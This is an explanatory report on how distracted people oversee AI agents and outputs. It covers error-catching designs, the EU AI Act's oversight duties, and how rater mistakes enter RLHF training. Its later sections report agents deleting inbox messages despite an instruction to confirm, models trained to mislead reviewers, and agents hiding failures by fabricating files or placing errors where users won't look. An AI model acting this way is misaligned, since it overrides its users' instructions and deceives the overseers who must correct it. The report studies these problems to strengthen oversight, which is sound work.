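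*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports that the largest manageable team was always at least as large as the fan-out formula's estimate, so fan-out is not always an upper limit. The two results can both be right if they define "manageable" differently. In the queueing example, a fifth agent would fill some of the person's idle time and increase completed checks by about 12%, but the average wait would rise from about two minutes to more than three. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an agent does while it waits. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports more accurate predictions from a model that accounts for the human element.

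A more basic problem with applying the formula to AI agents is that people usually know only how long an agent runs before it stops or asks something. In robotics, the running time means how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. An AI agent that works for six minutes may have misunderstood the task after 30 seconds. If an error that early can do serious damage, the agent can safely run unattended for only 30 seconds, and the formula gives 0.5/2 + 1 = 1.25, or one agent.

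The checking time is just as uncertain. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that a single task can generate about 3,200 words, which would take more than 13 minutes to read at the average adult speed of 238 words a minute. Someone who checks an agent's work in two minutes must skip most of it or rely on a summary, and someone with eight agents has only one minute for each.

Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that helps people plan tasks for several agents and see which ones need attention. In an experiment with 16 developers, those using the dashboard completed coding tasks at a 63% higher rate and ran about one more agent at their busiest moment. They said keeping track of the agents took less effort, but they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong.

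## Which designs help distracted people catch errors?

The manager in the budget meeting can fail at any of the six steps of a check: remembering to do it, reading the invoice, finding evidence, comparing, deciding and correcting. A design that helps with one step may not help with the others. Reminders helped people judge phishing emails while they were remembering digits, but a reminder wouldn't put the £85 rate on the manager's phone. A gaze-tracking camera like those in some cars would only confirm that the manager was looking at the screen. Researchers have tested designs for most of the steps, but nearly always on people who had no other task.

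### Waiting for a pause

If a request to check an invoice arrives in the middle of an argument about next year's budget, a manager has to stop following the argument or give the invoice half their attention. Software could hold the request until the discussion ends, when the manager has less to keep in mind and is more likely to remember to check.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) describes a test of when an AI programming assistant offered unrequested help. Of the assistant's 398 interventions, 53% led the programmer to reply or use the code, 12% disrupted the programmer's work, and 35% were ignored or not noticed. The assistant did best between pieces of work. Programmers engaged with 73% of interventions after a change to several lines of code and 67% of those after a run of the program.

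These figures show when people are willing to deal with an AI system, but not how well they check its work. A programmer who pasted in a faulty suggestion would count as engaged. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a system that withholds suggestions while a developer is typing fast or making many corrections, and the evidence for it has the same limitation.

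Holding requests until a person pauses also delays work, because an agent that needs an answer may have nothing else to do until then. If it does have other jobs, its requests pile up. A manager who leaves an hour-long meeting and finds 12 requests may review each one faster than if they had come one by one.

When an interruption is unavoidable, a cue on the screen could help the person find their place afterwards. Software could let the manager tick each invoice line after comparing it with the contract, so that line 7 is clearly next. Altmann and Trafton's theory predicts that such a cue will help, and the ticks could prevent slips like those in the UNRAVEL experiment. No published experiment seems to have tested such ticks on AI drafts.

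People who supervise an agent may benefit more from a reason to stay on the task while it works. Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent's window that points out decisions the agent has made on its own. In a test with 16 people making a web application or a video, users spent less time away from the task while waiting, and some noticed gaps in their instructions. But they also reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how Sidecar's suggestions related to what the agent was doing. Pu and colleagues don't report how many errors people caught.

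### Planting errors

Someone who has approved 39 correct invoices will probably expect the fortieth to be correct too. An employer can change that expectation by adding invoices with known errors and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Many airports do something similar with baggage screeners, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tells the screener it was a test. An airport can't easily measure how much this helps screeners detect real weapons, because real weapons are rare and nobody records most of the ones that get through.

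American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports similar advice for banks. Leigh Coney, a consultant, suggests that companies occasionally put errors into AI outputs, track how many their reviewers catch and share the results anonymously with the team. The article gives no trial results.

The best evidence that this might work comes from studies of people who saw an automated system fail for other reasons. In Manzey and colleagues' study, students who had side tasks to do accepted fewer wrong diagnoses if they had already seen the aid fail. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants resolved more silent defects once they had seen their earlier results. But early errors made no difference in Beck and colleagues' study, where participants got no feedback on them. Telling reviewers what they missed is therefore probably essential.

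Planting enough errors to make them seem common would add a lot of work. Suppose 10 of 1,000 invoices are wrong. The employer would have to add 100 faulty invoices to raise the error rate to 10%, or 980 to raise it to 50%. If reviewers missed 7% of errors at the 50% rate instead of 30%, as in the 2005 visual search experiment, they would check nearly twice as many invoices to catch about two more real errors.

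The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. The baggage-screening game suggests that practice at catching wrong hourly rates may not prepare a reviewer to spot an invented customer. And the software must remove every planted error before it reaches a customer, including those the reviewer approves.

Planted errors can show how careful reviewers are, even if they don't make reviewers more careful. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and about a quarter of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and rejected 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. An employer needs many planted errors to measure one person's detection rate, though. If a reviewer catches 10 out of 20, their true rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%.

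### Displays that match expectations

A clearer display makes an output easier to read and compare with evidence. It is also the only remedy here that researchers have tested on its own with and without a second task, although not on AI outputs. In *Divided Attention Amplifies the Importance of Expectation-Aligned Visualization Design*, Kim, Chinni and colleagues (2026) showed people colour maps of imaginary animal sightings and asked whether the left or the right had more. A legend explained the colours. In half of the maps, darker colours meant more sightings, as most people expect, and in the other half lighter colours meant more.

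In the first experiment, 84 people only read the maps. Another 83 also watched a panel of phone messages on the same screen and pressed a key whenever a message mentioned a pet. Among the people who also watched messages, the odds of misreading a map were about 1.7 times as high when lighter meant more. If they misread 5% of the maps with the expected legend, they would have misread about 8% of the maps where lighter meant more. Among people who only read the maps, the odds were 1.1 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance.

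In the second experiment, 117 people had only 1.75 seconds for each map. Those who also watched messages ran out of time more often, especially when the legend broke one of their expectations. But the messages did not measurably increase the effect of a confusing legend on the number of wrong answers.

The evidence that divided attention makes a confusing design more harmful is therefore fairly weak. The key results only just reached statistical significance, and they appeared in errors and speed in the first experiment but in missed deadlines in the second. Two other predicted effects did not appear. The evidence that the messages themselves did harm is much stronger. Even with the expected colours, people who watched messages had nearly twice the odds of misreading a map as people who didn't. A good display can prevent some of the errors that distracted people make, but it doesn't make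 up for the distraction.

A clearer invoice display could show the contract rate next to the invoiced rate, in the same units. This would take the manager no extra effort, but someone has to build the display and connect it to the right contract. If the software picks last year's contract, the two rates will match and the manager will see no sign of the error.

### Showing people where to look

Software that can't find the right contract might still colour the £80 to suggest that the manager look for the contract. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of highlighting with 120 online workers. They used an AI search tool to choose, from each of three pairs of cars, the one with more cargo space for its length. The tool was usually right about the first two pairs, but its first answer about the third often contained a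 wrong measurement.

A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it generates. For one group, the tool coloured a measurement red if its probability was 50% or less. For a second group, it also coloured the more probable measurements green. A third group saw plain text.

| Display | People who chose the right car from the third pair |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 26% |
| Red for uncertain measurements | 53% |
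| Red for uncertain and green for more certain | 58% |

The colours worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. In the plain-text group, 19 people asked the tool for the whole comparison in one question. All 19 were right about the second pair and wrong about the third, and only two asked a useful follow-up question about either. Among people who saw colours and did the same, there were 5 follow-ups among 24 people for the second pair and 15 among 31 for the third. People who asked again spent more time, but those with colours did not rate the tool significantly lower.

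The researchers' setup favoured highlighting. They gave the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one about the third pair, so errors were likely to appear in red and asking again was likely to produce the right answer. In ordinary use, a model can state something false with high confidence and repeat it each time someone asks. *SpanUQ* (2026) presents a method of estimating uncertainty for individual passages, and warns that its uncertainty scores are lowest for these confident errors. It also points out that readers may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted text.

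If so, highlighting could do more harm than good. Suppose people catch 26% of errors in plain text, 55% of errors highlighted in red, and 13% of errors the software fails to flag, because the lack of colour reassures them. The first two figures are close to the results for the third pair, and the 13% is invented. The software would then have to flag at least 31% of errors for people to catch as many as they do in plain text. Nobody has measured how many unflagged errors people catch in this task, so an employer can't tell what share the software needs to flag.

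Highlighting may also help less when people have no easy way to check what it flags. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 online workers answered difficult logic questions from a law school admission test, saw an AI system's advice and then answered again. The advice was wrong about half the time. When it contradicted their first answer, people resisted 44% of the wrong advice if it was in plain text and 62% if uncertain words were in red. With the red words, they also followed less of the right advice (52%, compared with 66% in plain text), although this difference could be due to chance.

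People became more willing to reject advice in general but little better at telling when it was wrong. In signal detection terms, their threshold for rejecting advice fell from about 0.3 to −0.1, while their sensitivity hardly changed, from about 0.3 to 0.4. A car buyer can look up a measurement shown in red, but someone with a logic question has to work out the answer again. A plain note telling people to verify the advice did better on the logic questions, though not in a second task that involved estimating quantities.

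Some highlighting marks the facts that support an answer instead of the doubtful parts. *HoT* (2025) reports that this helped people check AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions faster, but also made them more likely to accept the answers. That saves time if the answer is right, but an invoice with the £80 highlighted as a supporting fact could mislead the manager.

Colour might help distracted people more than others, because they can notice it at a glance. The Sidekick display combined colour with other features, so its success is only weak evidence that colour helps on its own.

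### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People who have already worked out an answer can compare the AI's answer with their own. Researchers call designs that make people think before they accept an answer "cognitive forcing functions", a term that also covers doctors' checklists and diagnostic pauses.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

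| Help from the AI | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs, combined | 27% | 57% |

The three forcing designs reduced the harm from wrong suggestions, with no significant differences among them. But when the AI was wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. The designs also did not improve overall accuracy. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people using them chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the AI's suggestion at once, so they may have rejected some good advice. They also found the system more complex.

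In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues tested whether deciding before seeing the AI's advice still helps people in a hurry. Online workers prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a set of logical rules. In an experiment with 316 people, some saw a timer that recommended 60 seconds for each alien. Among those with the timer, people who saw the AI's advice first followed its wrong or second-best recommendations more often than people who had to decide first. Without the timer, the order made no significant difference.

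Deciding before seeing the advice may protect people most when they are short of time, but it also takes longer. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, those under time pressure took 56 seconds per alien patient if they decided first and 39 seconds if they saw the advice first. Their average scores were 0.75 and 0.72 out of 1. At those rates, someone would earn about 4.0 points in five minutes by deciding first and about 5.5 by seeing the advice first. Deciding first would be worth it only if a wrong medicine did enough harm to outweigh leaving more patients untreated.

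In a newer study, *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested asking people for reasons instead of a first answer. They gave 129 university students eight AI suggestions for improving a data analysis proposal each student had just written. Four suggestions were sound and four were flawed, including one that cited invented references. Half of the students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while the other half also had to write a short reason.

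Students who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for those who didn't. They also accepted slightly more of the sound ones, 86% compared with 81%. By a rough calculation from these averages, their sensitivity (ability to tell sound suggestions from flawed ones) was about 1.3, compared with 0.5 for the others. The improvement therefore came mainly from better judgement, whereas the red words in the logic experiment mostly made people more willing to reject any advice.

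Asking people to decide on each item separately does not seem to be enough to stop them from accepting everything. Tao and colleagues gave a third group a single choice to accept all, some or none of the suggestions, and 32% accepted all. Among students who had to decide on each suggestion without giving a reason, 31% accepted all eight. A manager who returns to 12 held requests may therefore approve them all even if each has its own button.

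Forcing designs don't always work. In a study cited by *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three such designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. Neither the students nor the alien doctors had a second task, so we don't know whether a person in a meeting would write a useful reason or the first phrase that came to mind.

### Fewer decisions

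An employer can also spare people some checks by using automated review, such as Claude Code's auto mode, or rules that the user sets in advance. If software enforces a rule that an agent may never delete files, the rule protects the user equally well when they are distracted. An agent may not follow a rule that it is only told to follow. Yan cites a case in which an agent began deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox even though the researcher had told it to confirm before acting.

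In Yan's experiment, rules protected people less than being asked to approve every action, though they reduced the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9. Most of the rules told the assistant to ask for approval. People had approved 133 of the 148 unauthorised actions that went ahead when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically because a rule allowed them.

Firm rules could have done better in some cases. Every action that read private data was unauthorised, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without interfering with the assigned tasks. Only 10 of 35 people chose that rule, perhaps because they couldn't know that no task would need their private data. Across all categories, people's "never" rules blocked 31 unauthorised actions and 11 that the tasks required.

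The rules also didn't clearly save time. People who set rules spent an average of 129 seconds on permissions, including setup, compared with 142 seconds for those who approved every action, and the difference could be due to chance. The saving might grow over weeks of use, since people set each rule only once. But software has to recognise which actions a rule covers. When Yan simulated "never" rules with an AI classifier, the classifier let through 14% of the tools the rules should have blocked and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed.

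For actions that the agent can reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or a way to undo the action later, but tested neither. A distracted person could easily miss the countdown, so the undo option is more valuable. With it, the user could still do the last step of the check, correcting the error, after the meeting.

### When the remedy becomes another task

Distracted people have little attention to spare for writing a reason, answering first or asking a follow-up question. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people tend to find the most effective forcing designs frustrating, and that too much disruption can add to mental load. People may also learn to get past an extra step without thinking, as drivers did when they silenced attention reminders by nudging the wheel.

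Tao and colleagues saw signs of this within a single session. Many students justified accepting a flawed suggestion with phrases like "worth adding", and some gave the same reason, "Not really necessary", for rejecting every flawed suggestion. Ten of the 64 students who had to give reasons still accepted all eight suggestions. They took a median of 123 seconds, about as long as the more selective students who gave no reasons, so the requirement added time without making them selective.

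An extra step can even make people less critical. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot asked clarifying questions. People pointed out 23% of the planted mistakes next to a question, but 37% of the others. They may have assumed that the chatbot had got a point right because it had asked about it.

Still, students who wrote reasons were much better at telling flawed suggestions from sound ones. The objection is strongest when every output requires an extra step. Selective students took about 37 seconds per suggestion when they wrote a reason and 15 when they didn't. At that rate, writing reasons for 200 permission prompts a day would take an extra 73 minutes, and people would probably soon type anything that cleared the prompt. Writing reasons for only the five most dangerous prompts would add less than two minutes.

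If only a few outputs get the extra step, someone has to choose them. Rules can pick out payments above a certain amount or deletions that the agent can't undo. They would miss the invoice with the £80 rate, which looks like all the others, and software that checks for likely errors might miss it too.

Designs that make checking easier largely avoid the objection. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Showing the contract rate beside the invoiced rate would make checking that easy, while a box asking the manager to justify the invoice would not. Researchers could find out whether either design helps distracted people by testing each one with and without a second task. They could also measure performance on the second task, since people might catch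 more errors only by neglecting their other work.

| Remedy | Step it repairs | Evidence under distraction | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding requests until a pause | Remembering | No test that counted errors caught | Delays, and requests that pile up |
| Marking lines already checked | Remembering, comparing | None with AI drafts, but interruption experiments suggest it could help | A little effort for each line |
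| Planted errors with feedback | Remembering, deciding | Indirect, from students with side jobs who had seen an aid fail | Extra checks, and the risk of a planted error getting out |
| Clearer display | Reading, comparing | Weak support from colour maps read while watching messages | Work for the designer |
| Highlighting likely errors | Finding evidence | None for highlighting alone | Follow-up time, and possible false reassurance about unflagged errors |
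| Deciding first | Deciding | Helped under time pressure, but untested with a second task | About 17 more seconds per puzzle under time pressure |
| Written reasons | Deciding | None | About 22 more seconds per suggestion |
| Standing rules | Removes some checks | None | Some useful actions blocked, and many decisions returned to the user |
| Undo | Correcting | None | Works only for reversible actions |

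## What do laws and AI training methods assume about the reviewer's attention?

An employer can choose to plant errors or keep AI drafts out of meetings, but a law could also require such measures. The European Union's AI Act already requires people to oversee AI systems that it classes as high-risk. AI developers also depend on human judgement, because they train models on people's ratings. The benefit of both the oversight and the ratings depends on how many errors people catch.

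### What the AI Act asks of overseers

High-risk systems include those that companies use to sift job applications and those that authorities use in asylum cases. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. Software that drafts invoices would almost certainly not be high-risk, so these duties would not apply to the manager's firm.

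*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its outputs, override them and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

*Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to follow the provider's instructions and choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

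Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now has them applying from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

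Articles 14 and 26 don't mention workload, interruptions, second tasks or the overseer's device, though some of their general wording could cover them. Article 14 requires oversight measures to suit the system's "context of use", and a regulator could argue that someone with 400 cases a day lacks the "necessary support" in Article 26. A provider could also set a daily case limit in its instructions, which the deployer would have to follow. But Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, and a provider can't know whether the overseer will be checking outputs during a budget meeting.

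General wording helps because a radiologist and a benefits officer need different limits. The rule on automation bias is more specific, but it aims to make reviewers aware of the bias, which experiments suggest is a weak remedy. For example, the medical students in Lyell and colleagues' study knew that the computer's warnings could be wrong, but still missed most of the unsafe medicines when the advice was wrong.

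Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise how the Act divides responsibility. The provider has to enable awareness of the bias, but the bias arises among the deployer's staff, partly because of how they work. Enforcement would be difficult too, because proving that an overseer relied too much on a system usually requires establishing what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards being written for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias.

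Such standards would need to cover more than multitasking. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reports earlier findings that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, and that it depends more on mental load than on multitasking. The harder an output is to verify, the more likely people are to trust it without good reason. An overseer could therefore have trouble checking a 60-page contract even in a silent room.

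*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, the right intentions and self-control. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes self-control as being in charge of one's own actions, which means not being tired or drunk. The AI Act covers power and knowledge in some detail, but neither of its articles on oversight limits how tired an overseer may be.

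The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, goes further in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The checklist is a non-binding self-assessment tool for EU institutions.

| Circumstance | Articles 14 and 26 | EDPS checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | Nothing specific | A maximum workload for each shift |
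| Second tasks | Nothing specific | No other tasks during oversight |
| Interruptions | Nothing specific | Nothing beyond the rule on other tasks |
| Long run of checks | Awareness of automation bias | Rotation between tasks, planted errors, and breaks after high-stakes decisions |
| Device | Suitable interface tools | Override buttons within easy reach, but nothing on phones |

### Can a required reviewer make a flawed system look safe?

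Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In 2022, Green argued that people mostly can't provide the required oversight, and that the policies therefore give agencies false confidence in faulty systems. An agency can point to the reviewer when someone questions the system, and the vendor can blame the reviewer when the system fails.

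*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) describes cases that support the first part of the argument. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but they had excessive workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia, staff were supposed to review debt notices that an automated system, Robodebt, produced for welfare recipients. Many processed the notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume.

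These cases show that review can fail when staff have little time or reason to do it well. They are weaker evidence for the second part of Green's argument, because they don't show that either government would have rejected the system if it had lacked reviewers.

A poor reviewer can be better than none, but can also lead to more errors if an agency chooses a worse system because it expects a person to check the decisions. Suppose an agency can choose between a good system that makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions and a cheaper one that makes 40. If it would use the cheaper one anyway, a reviewer who catches 40% of errors reduces the errors that get through from 40 to 24. But if it would have bought the good system had there been no reviewer, the number rises from 20 to 24. The reviewer would have to catch more than half of the cheaper system's errors for fewer to get through than with the good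 system and no review.

Defenders of human review accept much of the criticism. Gaube and colleagues write that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people have responsibility but no real ability to prevent harm. They reply that review should be one layer among several. Besides the person who checks each output, a developer can look for patterns across weeks of outputs, and a compliance officer can order changes. For example, someone who compared a month's invoices with the contracts might notice that one customer was always billed at last year's rate. They could do this at a quiet time and wouldn't have to catch every error before the invoices went out.

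The EDPS likewise treats oversight as one safeguard among several. In its checklist, it says a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into use until it is fixed. The AI Act partly reflects this view, since Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A company can't avoid those requirements by adding a reviewer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk.

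The main disagreement is about who has to prove what, and when. Green wants an agency to show that its reviewers can do the job and to get public approval before it adopts an algorithm. Articles 14 and 26 require a deployer to appoint capable overseers, but not to measure how many errors they catch. An organisation could probably point to training certificates and a stop button without knowing whether its overseers catch 80% of errors or 40%. US policy may develop the same weakness. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in US proposals for government AI.

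### How raters' mistakes enter training

Developers also use human judgement to train models. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores each answer to predict what raters will prefer. The developer then adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher.

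The scores usually follow a simple formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, the predicted share of raters who choose A is:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Rearranging the formula gives the difference in scores, ln(P(A)/P(B)). If half the raters choose each answer, the difference is zero.

Suppose answer A is correct but hesitant, and answer B is fluent but contains an error. Raters who spot the error choose A. Of those who miss it, 70% (an invented figure) choose B because it reads better. The fewer raters who spot the error, the more training rewards B.

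| Raters who spot the error | Raters who choose the correct answer | Score of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% | +1.8 |
| 40% | 58% | +0.3 |
| 20% | 44% | −0.2 |

When 40% of raters spot the error, training still favours the correct answer, but much more weakly. When fewer than about 29% spot it, training favours the wrong answer, and the model would learn to give fluent wrong answers of this kind even though no rater wanted them.

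The error earns a reward because the raters who miss it prefer something else about the wrong answer, such as its confident tone. If those raters chose at random instead, the correct answer would still win 60% of the choices even if only 20% of raters caught the error. Developers therefore need to know what distracted raters base their choices on, as well as how often they are distracted.

Raters who work online at home can be distracted like anyone else. Gould, Cox and Brumby (2016), in *Diminished Control in Crowdsourcing*, found that online crowdworkers often switched to other activities in the middle of a task. The study predates today's chatbots and didn't measure ratings of AI answers.

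Some people who help train AI systems also have very little time for each decision. The EDPS describes how large technology companies outsource content moderation to firms whose staff review and train automated moderation tools. When a tool flags a post as potentially harmful, a moderator has to judge it within seconds, and many moderators see violent material without psychological support. Judging a post is different from judging a chatbot's answer, and the EDPS doesn't report how many mistakes the moderators make. But if a developer uses their decisions as training data, that data will include any mistakes they make.

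In the 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to programming problems and questions about a long text were correct. After the model was trained with human feedback, its answers were more convincing but no more accurate, and people accepted more of its wrong answers than before.

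The people with the time limit judged the models after training and did not supply the ratings used in training. The experiment therefore shows that training can make errors harder to catch, but it doesn't show that hurried or distracted raters cause this. The models are also old by December 2026 standards.

### The proposed feedback loop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that poor checking and training could make each other worse. People who supervise agents for long periods get tired and approve actions quickly, especially when the agent gives a fluent reason. If the developer treats these approvals as evidence of success and trains on them, the agent learns to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. People check such outputs even less, so the next round of approvals is worse.

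A developer can cause this without intending to, by rewarding approval even though it wants correct work that someone has examined. Anthropic's paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, so a developer that trained on approvals like those would be rewarding dangerous commands.

Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent that could predict what a person won't inspect might put its failures there. They cite research in which agents hid failures from users, for example by making up files or replacing sources they couldn't open. That research doesn't show that the agents learned to do this from tired users.

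The other evidence supports separate parts of the loop. Drivers, pilots and coding testers became less attentive in some of the supervision studies, and Wen and colleagues found that training on preferences can make errors harder to catch. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, in which users gave favourable ratings to conversations that left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. None of this evidence shows that approvals from tired reviewers change a model in a way that makes the next reviewers less careful, and Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential".

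The loop also depends on how much of a model's training uses human approvals. A developer can instead reward code for passing tests, or have another AI model rate the answers. Mitchell and colleagues mention the shift towards AI feedback as a reason to doubt that human ratings will keep correcting models. But the same shift would limit the damage from distracted approvals, because fewer of them would enter training.

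An experiment could test the argument by training three copies of one model. The first would be trained on the choices of raters who compared pairs of answers in a quiet room with plenty of time. The second would be trained on the choices of raters who judged the same pairs while doing another task. The third would be trained on the quiet group's choices, with enough reversed at random to match the distracted group's accuracy. Attentive reviewers who hadn't seen any of the answers before would then check a mix of right and wrong outputs from all three copies.

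If Mitchell and colleagues are right, reviewers will miss a larger share of the second copy's errors than of the third's. If the second and third copies do equally badly, distraction has only added noise to the ratings. To show a feedback loop, the researchers would also need a second round in which distracted raters judged the new copies' answers. Those raters should catch fewer of the second copy's errors than of the third's, and training on their choices should widen the gap.

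Developers could also look for signs of the loop in ordinary use. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether an agent's messages become more confident or easier to skim as its user gets tired. This would be weaker evidence because the work at the end of a long session often differs from the work at the start. Developers could learn more by having someone carefully re-examine a random sample of approved actions before using the approvals in training.

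### How many errors get past review?

The value of a review depends on the errors that remain afterwards, whether the reviewer is checking invoices, asylum decisions or training data. If an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 20 are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors lets 4 through, while one who catches 40% lets 12 through.

An organisation might add a second reviewer because the first is distracted. If the second also catches 40% of the errors they see, and the two reviewers' misses are independent, an average of 7.2 of the 12 remaining errors get through, which is still more than one attentive reviewer would miss. Even three distracted reviewers would let 4.3 errors through on average.

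But reviewers in the same organisation usually work under the same conditions, so they tend to miss the same errors. In the invoice example, suppose that 8 of the 20 errors are visible on the phone's screen and the other 12 appear only when someone opens the contract. A reviewer who catches those 8 and never opens a contract has a detection rate of 40%, and adding a second reviewer who works the same way doesn't raise it.

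Shared busy periods also make both reviewers more likely to miss the same errors. Suppose each catches 70% of errors on quiet days and 10% on busy days, and half of all errors occur on each kind of day. Each catches 40% overall, so if their misses were independent across all days, both would miss 36% of errors. If their misses are independent only within each kind of day, both miss 9% of errors on quiet days and 81% on busy days, or 45% overall.

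| Review | Errors that get through, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| One reviewer who catches 80% | 4 |
| One reviewer who catches 40% | 12 |
| Two who catch 40% each, with independent misses | 7.2 |
| Two who catch 40% each, with the same busy days | 9 |
| Two who catch 40% each, neither of whom opens the contract | 12 |

A second reviewer can also make the first less careful, since each may expect the other to catch mistakes. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they identified a risk that two overseers would each take too little responsibility. If this lowered each reviewer's detection rate from 40% to 30%, then 9.8 errors would get through even if their misses were independent.

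The AI Act requires two reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 doesn't require the two people to have different evidence or working conditions, so both could be checking the match at the end of the same long shift.

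### What to measure before relying on review

The most important number is the detection rate under real working conditions. A company that tests its reviewers in a quiet training room might find that they catch 80% of errors and expect them to miss 4 out of 20. If the same people then review drafts on their phones during meetings and catch 40%, they will miss 12. The company could instead plant errors in reviewers' ordinary work and record the results separately for phones and computers, and for the start and end of a shift.

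The EDPS checklist suggests tracking how often reviewers override the system, as well as their detection rate. The override rate is easier to measure but can mislead. Suppose one reviewer catches 16 of the 20 errors and wrongly rejects 1% of the 980 correct outputs, for about 26 overrides in total. Another catches only 8 errors but wrongly rejects 2% of the correct outputs, for about 28. The less effective reviewer has more overrides, so an organisation that records overrides also has to find out how many were justified.

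Planted errors may not resemble the real ones, so someone should also re-examine a sample of approved outputs. The EDPS gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate for decision logs. If the reviewer missed 12 errors in a batch, a random 10% sample would contain none of them about 28% of the time. If the reviewer missed 4, the figure would be about 66%. A clean sample from one batch is therefore weak evidence of how careful the reviewer was. Over ten such batches, the samples would contain about 12 errors in the first case and 4 in the second, a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance. Whoever re-examines the outputs needs the contract and enough time, or they will miss the same errors.

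Before adding a second reviewer, an organisation should give both reviewers the same planted errors and count how many they both miss. If each misses 60 out of 100 and their misses are independent, they will both miss about 36. Where one reviewer would let 12 errors through, adding the second would then reduce that number to about 7.2. If they both miss the same 50, the second reviewer would reduce the 12 only to 10. The European Data Protection Supervisor also suggests recording how often reviewers agree, but two people who approve everything without reading it will always agree.

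An organisation also has to track whether the errors reviewers notice are corrected, because an uncorrected error still gets through. It should repeat the measurements when the AI system changes, since reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors once errors become rarer.

Measuring reviewers' performance can change how they review. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating a missed planted error as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, different work or more training. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff. Reviewers who fear for their jobs might reject anything slightly odd, which would raise their detection rate but also make them reject many correct outputs. An organisation would notice this only if it also recorded false alarms.
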